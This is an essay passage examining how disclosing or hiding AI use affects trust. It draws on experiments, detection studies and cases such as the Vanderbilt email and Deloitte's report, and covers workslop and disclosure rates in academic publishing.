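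The result also conflicts with the hiring and coding experiments, in which frequent AI users imposed little or no penalty. Participants in those experiments judged people doing work they might use AI for themselves, whereas Schilke and Reimann's experiments covered many other roles, including professors and investment funds. People may tolerate AI in their own line of work but be stricter about services they depend on. That would explain both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly.

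### Departures from the expected way of working

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people no longer see the conduct as proper for the role or task. People expect a professor to grade and a designer to design, and someone who hands part of that work to a machine seems to have stepped outside the role. Glessmer quotes their finding that people trust a person who uses AI for a task even less than an AI system that does the same task alone. Dislike of algorithms can't explain that, because the system working alone relies on an algorithm at least as much. A loss of legitimacy could, because students expect a professor, unlike grading software, to read their essays with care.

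In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources telling them that she had started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six said her disclosure raised concerns about social appropriateness, and they then explained how it might violate three kinds of legitimacy. They said that using ChatGPT this way was not common practice, that she was not doing her job properly, and that deciding people's futures without looking at them was insincere.

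The researchers asked about her disclosure, but nearly all the participants they quote complained about what she did with the applications. None of those quoted said she should have kept it to herself. This supports the view that people mainly penalise the use of AI rather than its disclosure. The analysis left out the 54 people, about two in five, who had no concerns. The researchers had also defined each kind of legitimacy for the participants, and their definition of moral legitimacy included the word "sincere", so it is unsurprising that participants mentioned sincerity.

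In the next experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a notice from the managing director dismissing a coworker. Some learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Those who saw the disclosure trusted him about 15% less on average (2.38 versus 2.81). They also considered him less authentic and less committed to his job, and his way of working less typical.

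Schilke and Reimann propose that these judgments come in a sequence. People first notice that something is unusual, and this makes them ask whether the person is committed and sincere. The researchers acknowledge that their results fit this order but don't establish it, because they measured the three judgments without changing any of them independently. The results also fit a smaller role for typicality, which had almost no direct link to trust once the analysis included commitment and authenticity.

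If surprise sets off the other doubts, the penalty for using AI should shrink as its use becomes ordinary, since people would no longer stop to ask whether the director meant what he wrote. If people care about sincerity even when AI use doesn't surprise them, a generated dismissal notice could still seem cold once such notices are common. Reviewers at Microsoft, nearly all of whom used AI, imposed no penalty, which fits the first possibility. But code is a poor test of whether people care about sincerity, because few people look for it there.

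### The same story with another author

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments on how disclosing AI use affects judgments of creative writing, rather than judgments of people. The experiments ran between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 participants. In most of them, everyone read poems or stories written by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some readers that the author was human. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that ratings were 6.2% lower on average when readers believed that AI was involved.

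*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes repeated attempts to eliminate the penalty. The researchers compared poems with prose, first-person with third-person narrators, and human characters with animals and aliens. They had some readers judge the writing as art and others judge its logic and coherence. They also described AI as highly capable, or gave it a name and a gender. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but no change reduced it consistently.

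Presenting a story as a collaboration between a person and AI did not help either. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues used five stories that won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. Ratings of a story's appeal fell by 0.393 points when readers thought AI had written it and by 0.390 when they thought a person had written it with AI. Readers were not told how much the person had done, so they may have imagined someone typing one line and copying out the answer.

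Perceived authenticity explained the penalty most consistently, but perceived effort also mattered. In an experiment with 2,753 readers, those who thought AI wrote the story believed that much less effort had gone into it. Once the researchers adjusted for this belief, the AI label was associated with higher ratings. This fits the effort heuristic, but it can't prove that beliefs about effort caused the lower ratings, because readers who dislike a story may also conclude that it took little work.

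The rating of a story fell by 6.2%, much less than trust in a person, which fell by 16% to 20%. The scales differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but engineers also marked down the author of AI-assisted code more than the code itself. A reader can judge a story by how much she enjoys it, but she has only indirect evidence about the writer.

Raj told Dolan that the penalty persisted throughout the data collection. This means it was more than a reaction to the novelty of ChatGPT's first months. But the data end in mid-2024, when far fewer people used AI, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the penalty will last.

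### What recipients assume when nobody tells them

Many people seem willing to hide their use of AI. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* (2026) reports a survey of 7,200 adults in which 46% would not reveal AI's part in work under their own name, while 54% said that others should disclose it in equivalent tasks. The article treats this as a gap between what people expect of others and what they do. But the two shares add up to 100%, so they could describe entirely different people, and the figures don't establish such a gap. The company behind the survey, Use.AI, sells access to AI models and did not say how it chose its respondents, so even the separate percentages are weak evidence.

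Zhu and Molnar tested how people judge a writer who doesn't mention whether they used AI. Their 647 participants each read an email from someone called Alex, which was either a thank-you message from a friend, an application from a nanny, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT wrote all four. The researchers then gave different groups different information about the email's origin, and everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. In the table, zero is roughly the average rating across all groups, and one unit is roughly a standard deviation.

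| What recipients knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who didn't know whether Alex had used AI to write the email rated Alex as highly as people who knew Alex had written it without AI. Disclosing AI use lowered Alex's rating by 1.37 points.

The third row allows an estimate of how much people suspect AI when someone raises the possibility. Suppose they think there is a probability *p* that AI wrote the email, and that their impression is a weighted average of the two certain cases. Then 0.13 = (1 − *p*) × 0.39 + *p* × (−0.94), which gives a *p* of about one in five (19.4% in the researchers' calculation). The estimate varied from 14% for the cover letter to 24% for the nanny's application. For the group that knew nothing, the same method gives an estimate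 of zero, and the true figure is unlikely to be above 6% even allowing for sampling error.

Dolan (2026) recounts in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* that Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and new messages. The new messages were a post about a summer internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. The results were the same. When people knew that AI had written a message, they thought the sender had put less mental effort into it and that it reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. In the researchers' analysis, these two beliefs fully accounted for the penalty.

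Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day were no more likely than others to suspect it when nobody mentioned it, but penalised Alex slightly less when they knew about it. The researchers had expected frequent users to be more suspicious.

Zhu and Molnar suggest that the possibility doesn't occur to people. They compare this with an earlier study by Molnar and others from May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. When people judged someone who dined indoors or visited a crowded bar, they were as lenient as if they knew the person was vaccinated. They became more critical when the researchers prompted them to think about vaccination, even without telling them whether the person was vaccinated.

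Calling recipients "blissfully ignorant" is fair for those who knew nothing about AI, but less so for those who knew its use was possible. Participants had used a chatbot for messages on an average of 2.25 of the previous 14 days (16%), and they presumably wrote other messages themselves on those days. The chance that AI wrote all of a randomly chosen message was therefore probably well below 16%, so one in five is not a naive guess. A polished email of more than 200 words is more likely than most messages to come from a chatbot, which could justify a higher guess for these emails.

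The participants also seemed to underestimate how many people regularly use AI for messages. They guessed that 31.6% of Americans and 24.8% of the people they were close to did so at least once a week. Of the participants themselves, who may not be typical of the country, 37.9% had done so on at least two of the previous 14 days.

Teachers and students at German universities made the opposite error, with each group overestimating how much the other used AI. Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Are they just delegating?*, asked 236 of them how often they used AI for six academic tasks, and how much of the result was their own work and how much was AI's. Each group also predicted the other's answers, with a reward for accuracy. Students reported using AI more than teachers did and gave it about 16 percentage points more of the credit. Teachers expected students to hand over a great deal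 of their work to AI.

On average, predictions were wrong by about one point on the five-point scale of frequency and by 26 points on the 100-point scale of delegation. These averages include underestimates and ordinary scatter as well as overestimates, so the overestimation must be smaller than the paper's wording implies. The students apparently assumed that teachers used AI much as they did themselves, which psychologists call a false-consensus effect.

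A teacher can overestimate how much students rely on AI and still not think of it when she reads a friend's email. The German researchers asked directly about AI, whereas Zhu and Molnar's uninformed group had no reason to consider it. Teachers are also reading work they must grade. Molnar told Dolan that suspicion has become routine in universities, and that he and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes or bad personal experiences make people suspicious elsewhere.

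### Whether readers can tell

Suspicion of AI writing is of little use to readers who can't identify it. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch and two colleagues asked 4,600 people to identify AI-written self-descriptions for job, home-rental and dating websites. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance. They took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but language models use these too.

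People who often use AI tools for writing are far better at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, hired people to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by humans or AI. The majority verdict of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been reworded to escape detection. People who seldom used such tools did little better than chance.

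These results are compatible. The frequent users read whole articles and knew they were looking for AI, and combining five verdicts cancels out many individual mistakes. Someone reading a 50-word dating profile alone has much less evidence. Molnar still concludes, in a 2026 article republished by Katie Couric Media, that most people cannot reliably recognise AI text, even with detection software. The frequent users may also be less accurate on text from newer models, which write differently.

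Together with Zhu and Molnar's results, this suggests that heavy users can often recognise AI writing when they are paid to look for it, but read ordinary messages as trustingly as everyone else. A heavy user who hides her own AI use may therefore go unnoticed by people who would have caught her if they had looked.

In a June 2025 Pew survey, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. But 53% were not too confident, or not at all confident, that they could. Given the results of the detection experiments, their doubts are probably justified.

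Readers who can't reliably identify AI text will accuse innocent people if they try. Suppose AI wrote 30 of 100 student essays, and a teacher correctly classifies 52% of the AI essays and 52% of the human ones. She will accuse about 16 of the students who used AI and about 34 of the 70 who did not. About 68% of the students she accuses will be innocent, only slightly fewer than the 70% expected if she chose names at random.

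A much better reader, who catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly accuses 5% of honest students, would accuse 27 AI users and three or four innocent students. If AI wrote only five of the 100 essays, the same reader would accuse four or five AI users and about as many innocent students. How reliable an accusation is therefore depends on how common AI use is as well as on the reader's skill. The German study suggests that teachers overestimate how common it is.

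Molnar mentions a growing number of lawsuits against colleges by students who failed or were expelled over suspected AI use. Albers and colleagues cite interviews in which students feared both false accusations and penalties for admitting to AI use. Denying AI use can't fully protect a student who used none, since a guilty student would say the same. In the money-burning game, judges punished people who said they hadn't used AI slightly more than people who were observed not using it.

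### When silence costs less trust

Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers trust in the user by *d*, that exposure lowers it by *e*, and that a silent user has a probability *q* of being exposed. If silence lowers trust only when the user is exposed, as Zhu and Molnar's results suggest, the expected loss of trust from silence is *q* × *e*. Silence therefore lowers trust less than disclosure does, on average, whenever *q* is below *d*/*e*.

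The table uses the measured falls in trust after disclosure and illustrative falls after exposure. The last column assumes the largest possible fall, where exposure destroys all trust.

| User | Measured *d* | Break-even *q* if *e* is 30% | Break-even *q* if *e* is 50% | Break-even *q* if *e* is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor who grades with AI | 16% | 53% | 32% | 16% |
| Firm that advertises with AI | 18% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
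| Designer who uses AI | 20% | 67% | 40% | 20% |

If exposure would lose the professor 30% of his students' trust, for example, he can expect to lose less by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 53%. Even if exposure would lose him all of their trust, he could expect to lose less by staying silent if that chance was below 16%. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), another article by Schilke and Reimann, suggests that disclosure may be the better policy because exposure does more damage. By this calculation, that is true only if exposure is fairly likely or does other kinds of damage.

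Suspicion without proof slightly lowers the break-even probability. When Zhu and Molnar's participants knew that AI use was possible, they imposed about a fifth of the full penalty. If silent users always receive that fifth unless someone exposes them, the expected penalty for silence becomes *q* × *e* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2*d*. For the professor with an *e* of 30%, the break-even probability falls from 53% to about 48%.

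Repetition matters more, because a small risk of exposure adds up. A professor who grades 50 assignments with AI, each with an independent 2% chance of exposure, has a 64% chance of being exposed at least once. If he tells his students in the first week, he presumably loses the 16% once rather than 50 times. People who use AI every day for the same readers therefore have more reason to disclose it than people who use it once for a stranger.

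The calculation also includes only trust. A lawyer whose client discovers an invented citation may lose her licence as well as the client's trust, and a student may lose a degree. These losses aren't capped at 100% as a loss of trust is, so they can make silence a bad choice even when exposure is unlikely. But someone who stays silent also keeps whatever the AI's help earned her, such as a job she might not have got if she had disclosed it.

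Where a university or employer requires people to disclose AI use, anyone caught hiding it faces a penalty for breaking the rule. Schilke and Reimann warn that a weakly enforced requirement mostly hurts the people who obey it, who are trusted less for disclosing while others quietly ignore the rule. They suggest enforcing it with AI detectors, which Glessmer calls questionable. If detectors wrongly flag honest work, stricter enforcement also leads to more false accusations.

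The calculation leaves out the value of honesty. A student may want to know that AI graded her essay so she can ask a person to review it, and an employer may want to know whether an applicant can write without help. The professor who stays silent keeps trust that his students might withdraw if they knew. Someone who thinks he owes them the truth will not count that trust as a gain.

Undisclosed AI use can also harm people who don't use AI. Recipients now give senders the benefit of the doubt, and senders who don't disclose AI use take advantage of this. If recipients came to think that any message had a 40% chance of being AI-generated, Zhu and Molnar's formula implies that their impression of every sender, including those who wrote every word themselves, would fall by about 0.53 points. Molnar reports that employers have already begun to give less weight to cover letters and more to personal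 recommendations, which puts applicants without connections at a disadvantage.

Schilke and Reimann's other proposal is to make AI use normal and accepted at work. If disclosure reduced students' trust in the professor by 8% instead of 16%, the break-even probability would halve and he would have less reason to hide his AI use. Glessmer asks whether we should want this, because it assumes that using AI, in this case for grading, is acceptable.

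## Undisclosed AI in professional work, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, journalists have documented a few cases in which people learned that AI had helped produce work they had trusted or paid for. Such people can respond more strongly than participants in an experiment, who can at most give an AI user a low rating or destroy a small bonus. Students can demand an apology or their tuition back, and a government can ask for a refund.

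These cases are a biased sample. AI help that a writer doesn't disclose to the recipient becomes news only if somebody notices it, and people mostly notice it when the writer has been careless. Newspapers don't report on consultants who draft with a chatbot and then check every line. We therefore can't use the known cases to estimate how often AI-assisted work contains errors, or how often recipients find out about the AI.

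### Four cases

In February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University and injured five. On 16 February the diversity office of Peabody College, part of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, emailed its community about the importance of taking care of each other. A line in smaller type at the bottom credited the text to ChatGPT in the style of an academic reference: "personal communication, February 15, 2023" (NBC Palm Springs, 2023). The office had disclosed its use of AI, but where a reader could easily miss it.

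Students noticed the use of ChatGPT. HuffPost quotes Laith Kayat, whose sister attended Michigan State, on the irony of having a computer write about togetherness "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". An associate dean apologised the next day and called using ChatGPT "poor judgment", according to *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023) in the student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler. Castillo (2023) reports in *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting* that two associate deans then stepped back from their duties during a review.

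Two years later, Ella Stapleton, a final-year student at Northeastern University, found an instruction to ChatGPT halfway through her business professor's notes on models of leadership: "expand on all areas. Be more detailed and specific." The professor had not told the class that he used AI, and his syllabus barred students from using it without permission (Hill, 2025, *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it*).

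Stapleton filed a formal complaint with the business school and requested a refund of the course's cost, more than $8,000. The university refused. Her complaint cited the professor's undisclosed use of AI and other problems with his teaching, according to *NYT article* (2025), a post about Hill's report on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The professor told Hill that he had posted the notes online as a resource and had not used them in class, according to The Huntington News, a Northeastern student newspaper. He had not noticed anything wrong with them at the time, and later said he regretted not reviewing them more carefully.

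The third case involved much more money. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000) to review how the government enforces the conditions attached to welfare payments. Deloitte's 237-page report appeared in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found that some of its sources did not exist.

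*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes a Deloitte report that contained three non-existent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In an enquiry that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released, a journalist questioned, among other things, the report's references to a 2021 book on the administration of welfare. On 3 October, before a long weekend, a corrected version replaced the original on the department's website. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed for the first time that it had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to BusinessNow.mt.

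Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee but maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. The department agreed that the recommendations remained valid. SightsIn Plus reported that the department might include stricter terms on AI in future contracts, and that Senator Deborah O'Neill said Deloitte had a "human intelligence problem". The following month, Fortune (2025) reported a similar case involving Deloitte in Canada.

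*AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) recounts a televised dispute in late 2026 between Zenia Stampe, Denmark's culture minister, and Martin Thorborg, an entrepreneur who had used AI while writing his autobiography. Stampe concluded that he had therefore not written the book himself. As Bjerre describes it, she objected to the claim of authorship, not to mistakes in the book or secrecy about how Thorborg had produced it.

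### Anger at errors and anger at AI use

The errors explain most of what happened to Deloitte. If a consultant there had invented the references and the court quotation himself, without software, the department would have had at least as good a reason to ask for a refund, and might have suspected fraud. If Deloitte had used the same tools and every reference had been correct, Rudge would have had nothing to report, and the firm would probably have kept its whole fee.

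AI still affected what readers could infer from the errors. Language models readily make up books, which scholars seldom do by accident, so a made-up book in an AI-assisted report suggests that nobody looked it up. Deloitte's assurance that the findings were sound may well have been true, since consultants can reach their conclusions from files and interviews and add references afterwards. But in that case the findings did not rest on the references, although readers would assume they did, and other parts of the report may also have gone unchecked.

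The same two suppositions give the opposite result at Vanderbilt. Daily Hive calls the email vague and points out that it mentioned "shootings" when there had been only one. But if a dean had typed those words herself, few students would have protested, since universities send many vague emails. If ChatGPT had written a moving and accurate message, Kayat's objection would still have applied, because his complaint was that nobody had reflected on the deaths. The dean's apology supports this reading, since in it she stood by the email's message of inclusivity and apologised for using ChatGPT to write it.

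Stapleton complained that the notes contained mistakes, that the professor had not disclosed the AI, and that she was paying for his teaching. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1071*, she also accused him of hypocrisy because of the rule in his syllabus. That is her weakest complaint. Students write essays partly to learn and partly to show what they know, and AI can defeat both purposes, but a professor writes notes to inform students and might do that well with software. Her complaint about quality is harder to answer, because he had not read the notes closely enough to notice an instruction to ChatGPT in the middle of them.

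These cases differ in large part because the recipients wanted different things from the work. The Australian government wanted reliable advice and had little reason to care how hard anyone worked on it, while Vanderbilt's students wanted evidence that somebody in charge had thought about them. This matches the experiments in which people were judged far more harshly for using AI to write vows and apologies than for using it to write code and schedules.

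### What a letter used to show

A recipient can also have a practical reason to object to good text, because it used to be hard to write. A clear, well-informed cover letter showed an employer that the applicant could write, understood the job and wanted it enough to spend an evening on the letter. Economists call such evidence a signal. A signal can be informative even if it is useless in itself, as long as it is much harder for some people to produce than for others. Stafford notes in *When trusted signals collapse* that biologists use the same theory to explain features of animals' bodies.

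Suppose that 30 people want a job and ten of them are able. Writing a good letter takes an able applicant one hour and a weak applicant four. The employer has time for ten interviews and interviews only people who send a good letter, choosing at random if there are more than ten. Every applicant would spend up to three hours to get an interview.

The ten able applicants each write a letter, get an interview and gain a net two hours. A weak applicant who wrote a letter would compete with them for ten interviews. His 10 in 11 chance of getting one would be worth about 2.7 hours to him, but the letter would take him four hours to write. He therefore doesn't write, and the employer interviews only able people without having to read anything closely.

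Then a chatbot lets anyone write an equally good letter in five minutes. All 30 apply, and each has a one-in-three chance of an interview, which is worth one hour.

| | Before the chatbot | After the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a letter to an able applicant | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Cost of a letter to a weak applicant | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| Letters the employer receives | 10 | 30 |
| Able people among the ten interviewed | 10 | 3.3 on average |
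| Average net gain to an able applicant | 2 hours | 55 minutes |
| Average net gain to a weak applicant | None | 55 minutes |

The letters are as good as ever, but the employer can no longer tell from them which applicants are able. She has three times as many to read and does no better than if she chose at random. Applicants save a total of seven and a half hours of writing, but the able ones are worse off.

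The signal would lose some of its value even if the chatbot saved everybody the same proportion of their time. If it halved the time, a letter would take an able applicant 30 minutes and a weak one two hours. Weak applicants would then start to apply, and more would join them until the chance of an interview was worth exactly two hours to them. That would happen at 15 letters, five of them from weak applicants. About a third of the people interviewed would therefore be weak, even though a letter would still take them four times as long as it took able applicants.

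Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and freelancers bid for them. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price of the bid is valuable. The researchers used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for freelancers who sent tailored applications before such models became available to applicants, but not afterwards.

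Galdin and Silbert then used a mathematical model of the market to simulate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often than in the market before language models. These percentages are estimates for a market where applications carry no signal at all, and real employers can turn to reviews or test tasks instead. The change in what employers would pay for is more direct evidence. That change could happen without any hostility to AI, because even an employer who likes chatbots learns little from a letter that anyone could have generated.

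Other studies suggest that the loss is often only partial. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, generative AI made evaluators 4% to 9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Once recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good human-written letters more. Signalling theory predicts this, because a letter shown to be written without help still takes a weak applicant four hours.

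The theory also applies to a condolence note, which signals care rather than ability. Spending half an hour thinking about a colleague's dead father is less of a burden for someone who is fond of her than for someone who isn't. Either of them can generate a note in a minute, so the office worker who received one couldn't tell from it whether her colleague was fond of her, however well written it was.

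Signalling better explains why recipients stop relying on well-written text than why they get angry. An employer who knows all applicants use chatbots can ignore their letters without resenting them. Anger makes more sense while many recipients still assume people write their own messages, because a sender who does not disclose using AI gets credit for effort they did not make.

### Work passed on to the reader

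If a writer doesn't check a document, each careful reader has to check it separately. Suppose a manager saves three hours by generating a memo with AI and sending it without reading it, and six colleagues then each spend 40 minutes working out which parts are true. They lose four hours in total, so the office loses an hour overall. With only three colleagues, it would gain an hour.

The manager sees the hours he saves but not those his colleagues lose. This helps explain how a person can find AI useful and still be irritated when others use it. Rudge did this kind of work on the Deloitte report without pay from the firm.

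In September 2025 researchers from BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab named such material "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. They had surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

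Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was AI-generated "workslop" (The Decoder, *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*). It came most often from coworkers at their own level, and 18% of it went from staff to managers. More than half the recipients were annoyed, and about half thought the sender less creative, capable or reliable (Fortune, 2025).

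BetterUp has a commercial interest in a large estimate of the damage from workslop. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes it as a leadership coaching platform, and in an infographic about the survey, BetterUp calls workslop a leadership problem and recommends its own product as the solution. Stanford's involvement is some reassurance about the survey itself.

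The estimates of $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop. If it applied to everyone, the annual cost would be about $22 million. The costs are also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 15.4% of the work people receive is workslop. If an employee's time is worth $40 an hour, $186 covers less than five hours a month, or two to three incidents at two hours each. That would be 15.4% of the work she receives only if she received about 15 pieces a month. Perhaps people discard most workslop at a glance and remembered the bad cases when they estimated two hours, or perhaps 15.4% is too high.

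Another problem with the definition is that respondents usually had to guess whether AI had produced the work. Axios quotes the researchers describing a recipient who begins to wonder whether the sender had simply used AI. Padded reports were common in offices long before ChatGPT, and people who now receive one may blame AI for it. The survey shows that many workers receive hollow documents that they attribute to AI, but without a similar survey from before 2022, it can't show how much of the problem is new.

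A later survey covered nearly 2,300 workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom between September 2025 and March 2026. BetterUp reports that among Canadian desk workers, 44% had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted having sent it, but on average only 15% saw their own AI-generated output as low quality. The 44% covers a single month and the 55% does not, so the figures don't show that people send more workslop than they receive. But respondents were surprisingly frank about sending it, and many of the people who complain about workslop must also have sent some.

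Employees may send workslop because of pressure from above rather than laziness. Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, describes executives who feel pressure to require AI use while boards push for smaller teams. An employee who has twice as many reports to write and has been told to use AI will probably send some he has barely read. His colleagues see only the report, and about half will think less of him for it.

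### The contract between writer and reader

The computer company Oxide argues in its guidance for employees that prose from language models breaks a "social contract" between writer and reader. Writing usually takes more work than reading, so readers presume that the writer has made the greater intellectual effort. A reader who struggles with a passage can therefore assume that the writer understood it and that it is worth rereading. If a model wrote the passage, perhaps nobody understood it. Oxide adds that readers who recognise generated prose will wonder whether the ideas are generated too.

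Oxide's argument is about the reader's time, so it applies even to correct text. A reader can't know in advance whether a 20-page proposal is worth an afternoon of study. She studies it because she trusts that its author has already studied it too.

Bryan Cantrill, who wrote the guidance, also takes an unusual view of disclosure. Nielsen (2026), in *Using LLMs at Oxide*, quotes him as writing that to volunteer that a model generated one's work is "to implicitly distance oneself from the responsibility for the content". On this view, an engineer who sends a design and says a chatbot wrote most of it is excusing himself in advance for its mistakes. This may be another reason disclosure reduces trust, alongside the doubts about legitimacy that Schilke and Reimann found. Cantrill's implied remedy is for writers to take full responsibility for the text, which they can do only if they have understood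 it.

One reply is that readers should judge a text on its merits, since whether a person or a model wrote it doesn't change whether its references are correct or its explanations useful. Prospect's *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author* notes that apparently AI-generated stories have won prizes, and the judges presumably thought those stories good. On this view, a reader who admires a story and then thinks less of it after learning how it was written is judging the author instead of the story. The contract is also partly a fiction, since people have always dashed off careless emails and politicians have long signed letters that their staff wrote.

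Readers can follow this advice only when the merits are easy to check. A programmer can run tests on a function, and anyone can see whether a schedule has two meetings at the same time. But a reader judging a 237-page report would have to look up its references and read the court judgments it quotes, which is the work the department had paid Deloitte to do. Most readers have to rely on the author's care for most of what they read.

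Bjerre offers a better reply, which holds authors responsible for their work without requiring effort. He argues, following the French theorists Roland Barthes and Michel Foucault, that an author is the person who can answer for a text and need not be its only source. He is concerned with how people divide the work with machines and how this affects their judgment. He cites a 2026 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which using AI as a second opinion raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82% while the doctors remained responsible. He thinks that AI does harm when it weakens people's ability to understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for the work.

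Bjerre and Oxide disagree less than they seem to. Oxide wants evidence that the writer understood the text, and effort is only the usual evidence. A researcher who has thought about a problem for three years and has a model put her notes into fluent English understands every sentence and can answer questions about it. She keeps what is valuable in the contract even if her reader spends longer on the final wording than she did. But the reader can't tell this from the text, because someone who understood nothing could have produced the same text with a model.

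By Bjerre's standard, nobody at Deloitte could have answered for the invented quotation, and the Northeastern professor could not answer for notes whose problems he had not noticed. Thorborg can presumably answer for an account of his own life, so he would count as its author even if a model supplied many of the sentences. Stampe was using "written" in its more ordinary sense.

The standard works less well for the Vanderbilt email. The associate dean took responsibility for it and said that she and her colleagues believed its message. The students were still angry because they had wanted the office to think about the shooting in the first place, which it could not do by taking responsibility afterwards.

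### Disclosure in research

Scientists have more explicit rules about AI than most other professionals. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI by January 2025. Nearly all of these policies let authors use AI but required them to declare it, and only 27 journals banned it. The researchers then estimated from word patterns how much AI-generated text the journals contained, and found that it grew at about the same rate with or without a policy.

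Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could analyse, 76 disclosed AI help with writing, or about 0.1%. The share rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then, the researchers estimate, one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed signs of it. Two thirds of the disclosures were in journals with a policy on AI, which is roughly the share of journals that had one. The policies therefore don't seem to have made authors much more likely to disclose.

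The ratio of 40 to one is rough. It compares a share of papers with an estimate that He and Bu derived from the wording of whole groups of papers. Their method can't distinguish between an author who had a model write a paragraph and one who only had it correct the grammar, and it can misclassify formulaic technical prose as AI text. They also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments, so they would have missed those that a few journals collect in cover letters or submission forms. But even if the ratio were four times too high, nine in ten users would have disclosed nothing.

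Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), a report on the study's publication in *PNAS*, emphasises one of He and Bu's suggested explanations, that authors fear for their reputations. The experiments on disclosure make this plausible. He and Bu also suggest that many authors don't know the rules or can't tell what they cover, and an author who asked a chatbot to fix his commas may honestly think there is nothing to declare.

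Mathematicians have become far more open about using AI. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. This fits two earlier counts of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the share had risen from 4% in April to 25% in August. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read what authors said about AI in every new preprint in two branches of mathematics from one week in September.

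| Count | Papers | Period | What counted as disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Journal articles in all sciences | 2023 to early 2025 | AI help with writing | 0.1% |
| He and Bu | Journal articles in all sciences | First quarter of 2025 | AI help with writing | 0.43% |
| Abrishami | Mathematics preprints | April 2026 | Any acknowledged AI use | 4% |
| Abrishami | Mathematics preprints | August 2026 | Any acknowledged AI use | 25% |
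| De Bie | 152 preprints in two branches of mathematics | One week in September 2026 | Any declared AI use | 40% |
| Quanta Magazine | New mathematics papers | By late November 2026 | AI contributions | About half |

The figures of 0.1% and "about half" don't show how much scientists' candor changed, because they come from different fields almost two years apart, and journal articles appear months after they are written. Most importantly, He and Bu counted disclosures of help with writing, while most of the mathematicians declared help with mathematics. In De Bie's sample, 53 papers declared AI use for the mathematics itself and only eight declared it solely for language, typesetting or figures. Those eight are 5% of the sample, which is much closer to He and Bu's latest figure, though AI may have helped write some of the other 53 papers too.

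Martin's website (2026) separately tracks mathematics preprints that disclose any AI use, those that disclose AI writing, and those whose prose shows signs of AI, disclosed or not. A fair comparison with He and Bu would use the second and third measures.

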